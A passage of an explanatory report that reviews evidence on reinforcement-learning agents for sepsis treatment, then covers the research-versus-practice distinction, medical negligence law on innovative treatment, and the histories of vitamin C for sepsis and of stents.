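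Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the rebuilt system was a different model and that one hand-picked patient proves nothing. They said the no-drug policy scored well because the method evaluates it only on the healthiest patients, and that this bias could not explain the AI Clinician's score because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. They had also barred treatments that doctors almost never used. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time.

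The reply shows convincingly that the rebuilt model tells us little about how the original would have treated that patient, but it is less convincing about the original's score. An evaluation method that ranks giving no treatment above ordinary care has a serious fault, and the AI Clinician's preference for vasopressors does not show that its own estimate is free of that fault. In the other 237 states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment at most 5% of the time. Komorowski and colleagues also reported that their simulator reproduced the patients' actual mortality of 22.5%, but this was a test under the doctors' policy. A simulator can pass that test and still be wrong about what would happen under a different policy.

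Both sides agreed that the system was not fit to treat patients. Komorowski and colleagues called it "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly. A 2023 study of how clinicians respond to such advice, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, still repeated an estimate that sepsis treatment models could cut mortality from about 13% to about 5%.

### Testing for known hazards

Some of the AI Clinician's developers later tested its safety in a way that did not depend on estimating outcomes. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, used expert opinion and earlier research to define four kinds of dangerous decision:

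- giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure
- giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient with high blood pressure
- giving no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid
- giving the maximum fluid dose to a patient with normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid

They then counted these decisions across 984,269 points in the MIMIC-III records. Doctors had made 21,489 of them. The original AI Clinician would have made 20,079, about 7% fewer than doctors, and a version retrained with a penalty for such decisions would have made 18,929, or 12% fewer than doctors. The original did better than doctors on three of the four hazards and did not differ significantly from them on the third in the list.

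This partly answers Jeter and colleagues. When blood pressure was low, doctors themselves gave no vasopressor and little or no fluid 54% of the time. They did so more often for patients who were less sick in other ways, and Festor and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have tolerated the low pressure deliberately. Some of the doctors' "dangerous" decisions were therefore probably reasonable, and perhaps some of the agent's were too.

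A check like this works even for a treatment that nobody has used, because it relies on medical knowledge instead of recorded outcomes. But it catches only hazards that the experts thought of, and an agent could avoid all four and still be worse than a doctor. The same study's estimates of the policies' values give another reason for caution. The original AI Clinician scored 99.5 and the doctors about 0. If the scale still ran from −100 to 100, as it did in 2018, the AI Clinician's score would mean that almost nobody died of sepsis.

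### When to add a second drug

When norepinephrine does not raise blood pressure enough, doctors often add a second vasopressor, vasopressin, but they disagree about when. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied this narrower question in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*. They trained an agent on data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals to decide each hour only whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined survival with blood pressure, lactate, organ failure and norepinephrine dose. They then evaluated the agent on other patients from California and on 10,217 from 227 other American hospitals.

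In those other hospitals, doctors gave vasopressin to 31% of patients. The agent would have given it to 87%, starting a median of four hours after shock began instead of five, when patients were receiving about half as much norepinephrine. After adjustment for recorded differences, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors' decisions matched the agent's (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

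This evidence is better than the evidence for the AI Clinician. A yes-or-no decision leaves many more matching cases than a choice among 25 combinations of doses, and the result was similar across three outside datasets. Kalimouttou and colleagues also looked for effects that could not be real, such as a link between following the agent's rule and dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour, and found none.

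The result is still fragile. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps, weighted the parts of the reward equally or gave somewhat less weight to later outcomes. When they adjusted for differences between hospitals and intensive-care units in one dataset, the odds ratio was 0.87 and the confidence interval just included 1, which means no effect.

Confounding could also explain it. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated an E-value of 1.46, which means a hidden factor could account for the whole result if it made following the rule about 1.46 times as likely and changed the risk of death by a similar ratio. By the same formula, a ratio of about 1.27 would make the result statistically insignificant. The records did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors dealt with it, for instance by draining an abscess, and either could plausibly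 matter that much. Early vasopressin may also be a sign that staff were watching the patient closely.

Kalimouttou and colleagues say that bedside use first needs more rigorous testing in randomised trials. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* quotes Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician, as saying that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians. SCCM's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* discusses another observational study from 2025 and concludes that the severity of shock matters more than fixed time limits in deciding when to start the drug.

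### How much depends on rare treatments

*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) measures how far the ranking of sepsis policies depends on treatments that the records barely cover. The paper studies ICU-Sepsis, a simulated intensive-care unit that other researchers built from MIMIC-III using an approach similar to the AI Clinician's. The simulation has 713 patient states and 25 treatments, and a computer can calculate exactly what share of simulated patients would survive under any policy.

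The simulator takes a treatment's effects from the records only if doctors used it more than 20 times in a given patient state. This covers 2,238 of the 17,825 combinations of state and treatment, or about one in eight. The simulator has to use invented effects for the rest. By default, a rare treatment has the average effect of the common treatments for that state. The simulator also has an option in which every rare treatment kills the patient.

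Alif and colleagues calculated survival under both assumptions. They also calculated the highest survival rate consistent with the records by assuming that every patient who receives a rare treatment survives.

| Policy | Patients who receive a rare treatment at least once | Survival if rare treatments are fatal | Survival if they are average | Highest possible survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using only common treatments | 0% | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
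| BCQ, limited to common treatments | 0% | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| BCQ, without that limit | 13.3% | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.838 |
| Modelled doctors | 47.6% | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 |
| Random treatment | 98.9% | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 |

Under the simulator's default assumption, patients given random treatments do almost as well as patients treated by doctors. The random policy mostly picks rare treatments, and the simulator replaces each one with an average of things doctors commonly do. If the simulator uses the same patient records but assumes that rare treatments are fatal, almost every patient on the random policy dies, and so do more than half of the doctors' patients.

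The lowest survival estimate for each policy counts every patient who receives a rare treatment as a death, and the highest counts them all as survivors. The share of patients who receive one does not depend on any assumption, because everything that happens before their first rare treatment comes from well-recorded treatments. Under the doctors' policy, 41.6% of patients survive without ever receiving a rare treatment and 47.6% receive one, so survival is between 41.6% and 89.2%.

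Within the simulator, one policy is certain to beat another if its lowest possible survival is above the other's highest. The best policy using only common treatments is certain to beat unlimited BCQ (0.875 against 0.838), but not the doctors, who could reach 0.892 if their rare treatments were very good. Without further assumptions, none of the 19 policies in this part of the study is certain to beat the doctors or even random treatment.

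Alif and colleagues then compared policies from 20 learning methods, each trained on 50 simulated datasets. Among pairs in which at least one policy sometimes used a rare treatment, they could tell which policy was better in only 6.6% without an assumption about how good those treatments are. This rose to 46.3% when they assumed "no hidden benefit", meaning that using a rare treatment is never better than the average of the common ones. But half of the conclusions that needed this assumption no longer hold if rare treatments provide just 9% of the largest possible hidden benefit. For unlimited BCQ, 10% of that largest benefit is only 0.4 percentage points of survival.

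The benchmark also cannot show what an agent loses by avoiding rare treatments. Whether its rare treatments are average or fatal, some policy that uses only common treatments does at least as well as any other. A method like BCQ therefore appears to lose nothing by excluding rare treatments, even if one of them would save many lives in a real hospital.

### What the 48% figure means

The modelled doctors give at least one rare treatment in about 48% of patient courses. An agent that uses only well-recorded treatments would therefore not be imitating doctors, because it would rule out rare treatments that are part of their ordinary care. Even a 5% chance of a rare treatment at each step gives a 49% chance of at least one over a stay of 13 steps.

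A treatment can count as rare in the benchmark because doctors avoid it, because few patients were in that state, or because the benchmark's makers divided patients and doses so finely. With records from ten times as many patients, many of these treatments would count as common even if doctors practiced exactly as before. The figure therefore describes this benchmark and its dataset, and the figure for another hospital could be much higher or lower. Alif and colleagues also stress that a rarely given treatment is not necessarily unsafe.

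The ranges are too narrow for real patients because they are calculated as if the effects of common treatments were known exactly. Alif and colleagues tested how much this matters in a different sepsis simulator, where they knew every treatment's true effect. When they used the true effects of common treatments, all 152,237 settled comparisons were correct. When they estimated those effects from simulated records, about one in ten settled comparisons was wrong. Ranges wide enough to account for this uncertainty settled no comparisons, even with 10,000 patients.

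Missing information was a bigger problem. Hiding whether patients had diabetes made 44% of the settled comparisons wrong, compared with 7.5% when nothing was hidden. These errors come from the common treatments, so no assumption about rare treatments can correct them.

### What needs a trial

Records are most useful for choosing among treatments that doctors already use often, when the data include the important differences between patients. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) conclude that records are more reliable for refining existing practice than for discovering new treatments.

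Even refining the usual treatments may be hard for sepsis. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians*, trained models on 33,779 patients to predict how severe a patient's illness would be 6 to 18 hours later. Giving the models the patient's actual doses barely improved the predictions, and swapping in other patients' doses barely worsened them. The doses doctors chose may have differed too little to have a visible effect, though Park and colleagues note that their models may instead have failed to use the information. If the differences were too small, the records contain little evidence about which of the usual treatments is better, and doctors rarely try the larger changes in dose that might matter.

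A randomised trial addresses both main weaknesses of records. Chance decides who gets the unusual treatment, so hidden differences between patients even out on average. The trial also produces the cases that records lack. If 1,000 patients enter a trial and half receive the agent's treatments throughout, researchers have 500 complete courses to study, compared with the 25 that Gottesman and colleagues found among 3,855.

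Estimates from the records suggested a very large benefit from the AI Clinician's preference for less fluid and more vasopressor. ARISE FLUIDS tested a simple version of that change and found no clear difference in days alive and out of hospital. The trial does not refute the AI Clinician, which adjusts doses to each patient and also covers other stages of sepsis, but it makes the size of the estimated benefit harder to believe.

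Researchers have begun to test reinforcement learning on patients in other areas of medicine. Kalimouttou and colleagues cite clinical work on insulin dosing for diabetes and a trial of personalised messages that encourage people to take their medication. These uses are easier to start with because feedback comes within hours or days and most mistakes are reversible. HospiMedica's *AI helps optimize therapy selection and dosing for septic shock* reports that the researchers plan to use their vasopressin model in clinical settings.

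Researchers can also test how doctors respond to advice without putting patients at risk. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) gave critical care physicians sepsis cases with AI advice and scored their choices by experts' ratings of each possible treatment. Such a study can show whether advice leads doctors towards treatments that experts favour, but not whether patients do better on them.

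## When may a clinician depart from standard practice without research review?

Before comparing early vasopressors with more fluid in 1,000 patients, a doctor needs research review, meaning approval from an independent ethics committee. But a doctor who thinks a particular patient would do better on an early vasopressor usually needs nobody's approval to give it, even if hardly any colleague would make the same choice. The need for review depends on what the doctor is trying to achieve and has little to do with how unusual the treatment is. An American commission made this distinction in the 1970s, and politics had considerable influence on where it drew the line.

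### The 1973 hearings

*The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics* (Beauchamp and Saghai, 2012) traces the distinction to hearings on human experimentation that Senator Edward Kennedy chaired from February to July 1973. Kennedy's opening statement was as much about ordinary medicine as about research. He thought doctors should use innovations on patients only after research had validated them, and that doctors' "almost unlimited freedom of action" led them to adopt new techniques too early. He asked whether the country could tolerate a system in which the individual physician was "the sole determinant of the safety of an experimental procedure".

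Jay Katz, a physician who taught law at Yale, told the senators that federal guidelines covered experiments but not treatment. He saw a growing trend to label some studies as therapy "because they then do not fall within the existing guidelines". When Kennedy asked for the hardest problems a national commission would face, Katz named the boundary between research and therapy.

Congress created the commission, usually known as the National Commission, in July 1974 and told it to consider that boundary. Beauchamp and Saghai think the wording of this instruction probably came from Katz, the only one of dozens of witnesses to speak of "boundaries". The commission therefore had to deal with two problems. Doctors could use new or poorly tested treatments without any outside check, and researchers could escape the checks on research by calling their work treatment.

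### Why the Commission left medical practice alone

In 1975, Robert Levine, a consultant on the National Commission's staff, advised it that nobody could divide everything health professionals do into research and practice without overlap. Some activities, including innovative therapy, were hard to classify. People disagreed about some, others were both research and practice, and patients were likely to mistake some research for treatment.

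The commissioners were alarmed that so much ordinary medicine had never been rigorously tested. Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher on the staff, suspected that Congress had wrongly assumed research to be inherently riskier than normal practice. He and others suggested that some innovative treatments might be riskier than a well-designed study. That is plausible, since a doctor trying something new may lack the written plan and oversight committee that a study has.

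The Commission still proposed no regulations for practice. Its legal task was to protect research subjects, and it had no authority to investigate the rest of medicine. Commissioner Robert Cooke also kept reminding his colleagues of the political opposition. He said a mandate that covered medical practice would have "raised such a fuss in Congress and in organized medicine" that there would have been no Commission.

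An early draft of the Commission's statement on boundaries gave hospital boards and professional societies a duty to appraise poorly validated techniques that doctors were already using. The Commission cut this passage when it reduced the statement from four pages to four short paragraphs. A more limited version survived in a separate volume on federal health services.

Beauchamp and Saghai conclude that the Commission believed practice needed more oversight than it had, but left open whether practice needs less oversight than research, because it lacked the authority and political support to settle the question. Beauchamp helped to draft the Commission's best-known report, so he is not a detached historian here, but the article relies heavily on transcripts and drafts from the time. If the article is right, doctors' freedom to innovate without review partly reflects what Congress would accept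 in 1974, and that freedom is weak evidence that anyone had studied such innovation and found it safe.

### The Belmont test

In February 1976 the Commission dropped Levine's view and declared that research and accepted practice are separate kinds of activity that do not lie along a continuum. Its definitions of the two appeared in the Belmont Report of 1979, which the US health department (HHS) still publishes as a guide to research ethics.

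Practice "for the most part" means interventions that are designed solely to improve an individual patient's well-being and have a reasonable expectation of success. Research means an activity designed to test a hypothesis and draw conclusions, and so to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", such as a theory or a statement about how things are related. It usually follows a formal protocol that sets out an objective and the procedures for reaching it.

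The commissioners added the words "for the most part" in 1978 because of cases like blood donation. Giving blood does not benefit the donor, so it does not fit neatly into the definition of practice. But it isn't research either, because nobody takes the blood to learn something general.

The Commission introduced the idea of generalizable knowledge to distinguish what researchers learn from what a doctor learns about one patient, such as the result of a blood test. American regulations still depend on this idea. Beauchamp and Saghai find it striking that the Commission, the regulators and bioethicists have never analysed it carefully.

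Under this test, a doctor can depart significantly from standard practice and still be practising medicine rather than doing research, even if the treatment is "experimental" in the everyday sense of new or untested. If an activity contains any element of research, however, a committee should review the whole activity. The sepsis example shows that the choice of drug has little bearing on whether a treatment counts as research.

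| What the doctor does | Classification | Research review first? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives one patient an early vasopressor because it seems best for that patient | Practice | No |
| Gives the same drug to every such patient for the same reason | Practice | No, but a major innovation should move into formal research |
| Chooses between the drug and more fluid by tossing a coin, to find out which works better | Research | Yes |
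| Chooses what seems best for each patient, but under a protocol designed to test the drug | Practice with an element of research | Yes |

The second row shows the Commission's attempt to limit innovation. It wrote that radically new procedures should undergo formal research "at an early stage" to determine whether they are safe and effective, and that medical practice committees should insist on this for major innovations. But the Belmont Report doesn't define "radically new", "major" or "early". A surgeon can perform a new operation on the first patient, and even the tenth, without research review unless somebody at the hospital objects. Critics have since challenged the line on several grounds.

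Katz's loophole also stayed open. In *Regulating for uncertainty*, Sethi (2019) describes how the surgeon Paolo Macchiarini and his team implanted synthetic windpipes in patients at Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden. The local ethics committee regarded the operations as compassionate care for individual patients, so they did not go through research review. The team still reported the first results as research in *The Lancet*, which later retracted two of Macchiarini's papers. An inquiry commissioned by the hospital concluded that a research ethics committee would very probably have rejected the transplants.

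### Paragraph 37 of the Declaration of Helsinki

The most widely recognised international conditions for trying an unproven treatment on one patient are in the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024). The Declaration sets out ethical principles for medical research, but its last paragraph, number 37, covers unproven treatments in ordinary care. The association rewrote that paragraph in 2024. *Synopse der aktuellen Version der Declaration of Helsinki*, from DGHO, the German society for blood and cancer medicine, prints the new text beside the 2013 version.

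| Condition | 2013 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Other treatments | No proven treatment exists, or known treatments have not worked | Approved options are inadequate or ineffective |
| Clinical trials | Not mentioned | The patient cannot enrol in one, and the doctor must avoid compromising trials |
| Advice | The doctor seeks expert advice | The same |
| Risks and benefits | In the doctor's judgement, the treatment offers hope | The doctor must weigh risks, burdens and benefits |
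| Consent | From the patient or a legally authorised representative | Informed consent, with no mention of a representative |
| Later research | Should follow, to evaluate safety and efficacy | The same |
| Information | The doctor must record it and publish it where appropriate | The doctor must record and share data when appropriate |
| Research protections | Not mentioned | Doctors must never use such treatments to get around them |

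In 2024 the association also removed the 2013 wording that a doctor "may use" an unproven treatment if the conditions were met. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some people had relied on that wording to justify therapies that trials had already shown to be ineffective. In the new text, the association instead acknowledges that doctors sometimes use unproven treatments and lists what they then owe the patient and other researchers.

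The condition about trials probably makes the most practical difference. Under the 2013 text, a doctor could give a patient an unproven drug while a trial of it was recruiting in the same hospital. Patients who get the drug that way are lost to the trial, so it takes longer to learn whether the drug works. Under the 2024 text, a doctor should consider the trial first.

For example, suppose a patient's blood pressure stays dangerously low despite fluid, norepinephrine and vasopressin, and no trial is open. A doctor could give methylene blue, the rescue drug that the sepsis guideline panel neither recommended nor rejected, after taking expert advice, weighing the risks and getting consent. The doctor would then have to record what happened.

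Consent is a problem because people in septic shock are often too ill to give it. For research, the Declaration allows a representative to consent for the patient. If no representative is available and the research cannot wait, it can go ahead without consent under a protocol that an ethics committee has approved. Paragraph 37 contains no such arrangement. Read literally, it is stricter about consent for one emergency treatment than the Declaration is for an emergency trial. The association may well have assumed that the ordinary rules on emergency care would apply.

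Neither version requires an ethics committee to approve the treatment beforehand. A committee becomes involved only if research follows, and the paragraph sets no deadline for that research. The Declaration is not itself a law, so each country's courts and regulators decide what happens to a doctor who ignores it.

### What an English court asks afterwards

Courts usually get involved only after something has gone wrong. A patient who sues a doctor for negligence has to show that the care fell below an acceptable standard and caused harm. If every departure from common practice fell below that standard, few doctors would dare to innovate.

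English law's standard for medical negligence comes from a 1957 case about electroconvulsive therapy, which passes a current through the brain. Mr Bolam, a voluntary patient in a mental hospital, had violent muscle spasms during the treatment, suffered fractures and sued (Brooke, 2015, *Patients, Doctors and the Law (1963-2003)*). His doctor had not used restraints, which many believed could make fractures more likely (MDDUS, *Not the man on the Clapham omnibus*). The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice "accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men" skilled in the field. The jury found for the hospital.

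A minority practice can satisfy the Bolam test. In 1995 the Court of Appeal accepted that 11 surgeons out of about 1,000 could be a responsible body. That is roughly as rare as treatment C in the emergency department example, which doctors chose 1% of the time. A surgeon who always followed those 11 would be about 4.5 nats from the profession and could still be within the law.

In 1997 the House of Lords, then the highest court, added a limit. A boy called Patrick Bolitho had trouble breathing in hospital, and the doctor responsible did not come. She said that she would not have put a tube into his windpipe even if she had, and experts disagreed about whether that would have been acceptable. According to Hong Kong Polytechnic University's summary of the ruling, a doctor cannot escape liability merely by producing experts who agree with her. Their opinion must also withstand logical analysis.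 A court may find that the opinion is not "reasonable or responsible", according to the judgment as reproduced in isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*. The judges expected this to happen rarely, and it did not happen in Bolitho's case, partly because intubating a small child is itself risky.

In England, a doctor who departs from common practice needs the support of a responsible group of colleagues whose reasons make sense. The size of the group matters much less. Many of the doctors who waited for a central catheter before giving vasopressors could have met this standard, and so could the first doctors to stop waiting.

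The Bolam test also decides which alternative treatments a doctor must tell a patient about. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court imagined a doctor who knows of ten possible treatments and considers only four reasonable. If a responsible body of opinion supports ruling out the other six, she need not mention them, but she must explain all four, including their advantages and risks. A doctor who favours an unusual treatment must therefore tell the patient about the usual one if she considers it reasonable too. Since the 2015 Montgomery ruling, courts have decided for themselves, rather than by the Bolam test, which risks she must disclose. They ask whether a reasonable person in the patient's position would care about the risk, or whether the doctor should know that this patient would.

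### When nobody has tried the treatment before

The Bolam test is hard to apply to a completely new treatment, because no body of doctors uses the treatment yet. In *Simms v An NHS Trust* (2002), the England and Wales High Court dealt with this problem before treatment began, because the patients' parents asked it to declare the treatment lawful. The patients, aged 18 and 16, had probable variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease with no effective treatment. They could no longer decide about treatment themselves.

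The proposal was to infuse the drug pentosan polysulphate into the brain, which nobody had done in a human patient with such a disease. The evidence came from animals infected with scrapie, a related disease. Untreated mice died after about 52 days. Mice given a high dose from day 10 lived 142 days, and those given a moderate dose from day 42, when they were already ill, lived about 72. Higher doses caused seizures in several dogs, and five died within a week of starting treatment. The Japanese scientist behind the experiments could not tell the court at what stage of the human disease the drug might work.

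The court allowed the treatment. According to 4PB's summary of *Simms v Simms and another*, the judge reasoned that the drug might help, there was no alternative, and treatment was in the patients' best interests. She added that the Bolam test should not hold back medical progress, because if doctors waited for full compliance with it, "no innovative work in medicine would ever be attempted".

Simms supports desperate measures for patients who have no other option. It gives much less support to a new sepsis treatment, because most patients with septic shock survive with existing treatments. A hospital can also require approval for a departure even if the law does not. The hospital trust in Simms warned that a favourable ruling might not settle the matter, because two of its committees would have to decide whether the operation could go ahead there.

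### Respectable minorities in the United States

American courts generally ask how similarly qualified practitioners would have managed the patient in the same circumstances. LSU Law explains that the standard is not simply what most of them would have done. Under the "respectable minority" rule, a doctor can defend against a negligence claim by showing that a respectable minority of the profession would have acted as she did.

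States disagree about how large or how reputable the minority has to be. *Panacea or Pandora's Box* identifies three versions of the rule. Some courts require a considerable number of supporters, others require a respectable or reputable minority, and others ask whether a reasonable and prudent doctor would have used the treatment.

The difference mattered in *Jones v. Chidester*, a 1992 Pennsylvania Supreme Court case about a surgeon's use of a tourniquet. The trial judge had told the jury that support from a "reputable and respected body" of experts was enough, and the jury found for the surgeon. The Supreme Court instead required support from a "considerable number" of recognised and respected professionals. The 11 surgeons the English court accepted might count as respectable in Pennsylvania, but they would probably be too few.

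Pennsylvania also makes the doctor prove that a second school of thought exists. In *Gala v. Hamilton*, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court reasoned that jurors have limited medical knowledge and should not have to choose between two acceptable treatments. The court also wanted to avoid discouraging legitimate minority treatment. The doctrine protects doctors who follow an established minority practice, but it does little to protect the first doctor to try a treatment.

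### Off-label prescribing

Much innovation involves drugs already in the hospital pharmacy. Regulators license a drug for particular conditions, doses and groups of patients. Doctors may generally prescribe it outside those terms, or "off-label", without asking the regulator. Methylene blue, for example, is licensed for a blood disorder, so using it for septic shock is off-label.

Off-label prescribing can be ordinary practice. Paediatricians routinely give children drugs that companies have tested mainly in adults, and for some conditions the off-label drug is the standard treatment. A licence reflects the evidence a company has submitted to the regulator. For other uses, doctors may have good evidence that no company had a reason to submit, or they may have almost none.

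Under the Belmont test, an off-label prescription meant to help the patient is practice, so it needs no research review. That remains true if thousands of doctors write the same prescription, as long as none of them is running a study. According to Beauchamp and Saghai, the National Commission repeatedly discussed treatments with too little evidence, including off-label uses. The courts apply their usual standard, so an English doctor still needs a responsible body of opinion that supports the particular use, but neither that standard nor the Belmont test requires anyone to collect the results.

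### The Medical Innovation Bill

In 2014 Lord Saatchi, a Conservative peer whose wife had died of cancer, tried to give British doctors more freedom to innovate through his Medical Innovation Bill. Under its central provision, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, doctors who went outside the "existing range of accepted medical treatments" would not have been negligent if they made the decision responsibly, which included consulting others.

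Supporters of the Medical Innovation Bill argued that doctors were practising defensively because they feared being sued. Pharmaceutical Executive's *UK Saatchi Innovation Bill Still Divisive* explains that a doctor might avoid a non-standard drug or operation because of the legal risk, even when the standard treatment offered little. In a briefing note quoted in Kingsley Napley's *The Medical Innovation Bill* (2014), Saatchi wrote that every patient should know that everything reasonable was being done to give them "a chance of life". Hansard's *Medical Innovation Bill [HL] Debate* (2014) records that Lord Woolf, formerly England's most senior judge, congratulated Saatchi on the Bill.

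The government wanted changes to the Bill. Earl Howe, a health minister, said that other doctors with experience of the condition should provide the oversight and that the Bill should "bring forward" the Bolam test, Pinsent Masons reported. At present, a doctor may not learn whether colleagues would support a treatment until experts testify in court, perhaps years later. Under the Bill, the doctor would have asked colleagues before treating the patient.

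The idea is attractive, but opponents doubted that it needed a new law. The Conversation's *Why the Saatchi bill has been flawed from the outset* argued that the Bolam and Bolitho tests already support responsible innovation. A doctor can consult colleagues under the existing law, and their agreement is good evidence that a responsible body of opinion exists. Both sides could cite Simms, because the court's warning about the Bolam test suggested that the law could block new treatments, but the court had allowed one that nobody had tried.

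Sarah Wollaston, a Conservative MP and former family doctor, went further in a Commons debate recorded in Hansard, saying that the Bill would remove essential protections, expose patients to "maverick doctors" and undermine innovation itself. Under existing law, a doctor is negligent if no responsible body of opinion would support the treatment or if the treatment is illogical. Hansard also records a gastroenterologist telling the Lords that he had constantly tried novel treatments for Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, with ethics committee approval and his patients' consent, and had never felt that he needed such a law.

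The organisations that defend doctors against negligence claims also opposed the Bill. The Medical Defence Union said in *Medical Innovation Bill more likely to inhibit than promote innovation* (2015) that there was no evidence the Bill was needed. The Medical Protection Society pointed out in *Medical Innovation Bill* (2014) that the Bill did not define innovation, so doctors might treat any departure from national guidelines as innovation and refer to colleagues the small decisions they now make themselves. The society later warned in its *Medical Innovation Bill* (2015) that the Bill would give doctors false reassurance.

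The opponents had the better case on whether the Bill was needed. These organisations know from daily work what doctors get sued for, and their members stood to gain most from extra legal protection, so they had every reason to speak up if fear of litigation were often stopping good treatments. Their opposition does not prove that defensive medicine is rare, because no one can count the times a doctor quietly chose the standard treatment out of fear of being sued.

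The Bill passed the Lords in January 2015 but failed in the Commons, where a Liberal Democrat MP blocked it, according to Anthony Gold's *The Medical Innovation Bill*. In 2016 Parliament passed a narrower law, the Access to Medical Treatments (Innovation) Act, which did not change the negligence tests. It allowed for a database of innovative treatments, including off-label uses, so that doctors could learn from one another's results. Nobody had set up the database by early 2019. Sethi argues that such a register could inform patients considering a treatment and give researchers a basis for proper studies, provided it included the failures.

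## How have departures in medicine turned out, and should they be confined to research?

Doctors who departed from standard practice have developed life-saving operations, but also treatments that harmed thousands of people. A new treatment can hurt the patient who receives it, but the larger danger usually comes when other doctors copy it. Earl calls the wide adoption of a useless or harmful treatment "runaway diffusion". This sometimes happens after rigorous research, but Earl thinks it is more likely when a treatment starts outside research, because doctors and patients both want to believe that it works and no study design corrects for that.

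### Vitamin C for sepsis

In January 2016 Paul Marik, an intensive-care doctor in Norfolk, Virginia, had a 53-year-old patient who was dying of sepsis after standard treatment had failed. He gave her large intravenous doses of vitamin C with hydrocortisone, a steroid. Early research had suggested that vitamin C might help, but according to Earl nobody had tried this treatment in people before. The patient recovered, as did the next two who received it. Marik's unit then made the treatment routine and added thiamine (vitamin B1).

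*Hydrocortisone, Vitamin C, and Thiamine for the Treatment of Severe Sepsis* (Marik, Khangoora and colleagues, 2017) compared 47 patients who received the mixture in the first seven months of 2016 with 47 treated in the same unit over the previous seven months. Hospital deaths fell from 19 (40.4%) to 4 (8.5%). According to Marik and colleagues, more than 100 trials over three decades had failed to produce a new drug that improved sepsis outcomes, so a fall this large would have been extraordinary.

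Under the Belmont test, giving the mixture to every eligible patient was practice and needed no research review. An ethics committee approved only the later comparison of records.

The comparison was weak. In *Vitamin C Is Not Ready for Prime Time*, Kalil objected that it was small, unblinded and not randomised, and that the earlier patients had more existing illness. The two groups also fell ill at different times of year. Only 60% of the earlier patients received hydrocortisone, so even a real benefit might not have come from the vitamin C. In *Response*, Marik accepted that the design was limited, but argued that he had a duty to share promising results and called for further studies.

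A randomised trial could have given Marik a much better answer from about as many patients. If a treatment cuts deaths from 40.4% to 8.5%, a trial with about 30 patients in each group has an 80% chance of detecting the effect. At the rate his unit was admitting eligible patients, it could have recruited 60 in about nine months. But a doctor who already believed in the mixture would expect about ten avoidable deaths among the 30 patients who went without it, while a sceptic would expect none. For this reason, the doctors best placed to run the first trial of a new treatment often find it hardest to justify.

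### What the trials found

The mixture spread quickly after publication. VCHRI (2021), a medical research institute in Vancouver, reported that many hospitals introduced vitamin C because of the study, and that some groups suggested doctors who withheld it were giving inadequate care. Vail, Wunsch and colleagues (2020), in *Use of Hydrocortisone, Ascorbic Acid, and Thiamine in Adults with Septic Shock*, found that the share of septic shock patients who received the mixture across 379 American hospitals rose from 0.03% before publication to 2.65% by the spring of 2018.

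Patients who received the mixture early died more often than the others (28.2% versus 19.7%). The difference shrank but did not disappear when Vail and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were. Confounding could explain the remaining difference, so this is weak evidence of harm.

Randomised trials gave clearer evidence. *Vitamin C for sepsis*, a review from December 2025, reports that no major trial of the full mixture found fewer deaths, though one found some improvement in organ failure. Most of the randomised trials used Marik's dose of vitamin C, according to *Reevaluating vitamin C in sepsis and septic shock*.

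Trials of vitamin C without the other two ingredients had mixed results. NEJM Journal Watch describes one with 167 patients who had sepsis and severe lung failure. Vitamin C did not improve their organ failure scores, but fewer patients in the vitamin C group died, which sustained hopes for a larger trial.

*Intravenous Vitamin C in Adults with Sepsis in the Intensive Care Unit* (Lamontagne, Masse and colleagues, 2022) reports the larger trial, LOVIT. Researchers in 35 intensive-care units in Canada, France and New Zealand randomly assigned 872 patients on vasopressors to vitamin C or a placebo. After 28 days, 44.5% of the vitamin C group had died or still needed organ support, compared with 38.5% of the placebo group. The confidence interval for the risk ratio (1.04 to 1.40) excludes 1, the value for no effect. The difference in deaths alone, 35.4% against 31.6%, could be due to chance.

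LOVIT's treatment differed from Marik's. A 70-kilogram patient in LOVIT received 14 grams of vitamin C a day, compared with Marik's 6, and Lamontagne and colleagues left steroids and thiamine to the treating doctors. A supporter of the mixture could reasonably say that LOVIT tested a different treatment, but the trials that used Marik's dose had not found fewer deaths either.

Whether some patients benefit is still not settled. *Vitamin C for sepsis* cites a reanalysis that put the probability of harm at 99% for patients on drugs to support their circulation, but also smaller studies that found fewer deaths in particular groups, such as patients on ventilators. *Intravenous Vitamin C in Severe Sepsis* describes a pooled analysis of eight trials in which high doses reduced early deaths from sepsis but not from septic shock. After this many trials, though, the mixture is very unlikely to prevent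 four deaths in five, the effect implied by the 2017 figures.

### Stents for stable heart disease

In stable coronary artery disease, the arteries that supply the heart are narrowed, often causing chest pain on exertion. In the 1980s doctors began to hold these arteries open with small tubes called stents. According to Earl, doctors introduced stents as innovative practice, and many came to use them as a first treatment because of the results of studies in the early 1990s that compared them with other procedures.

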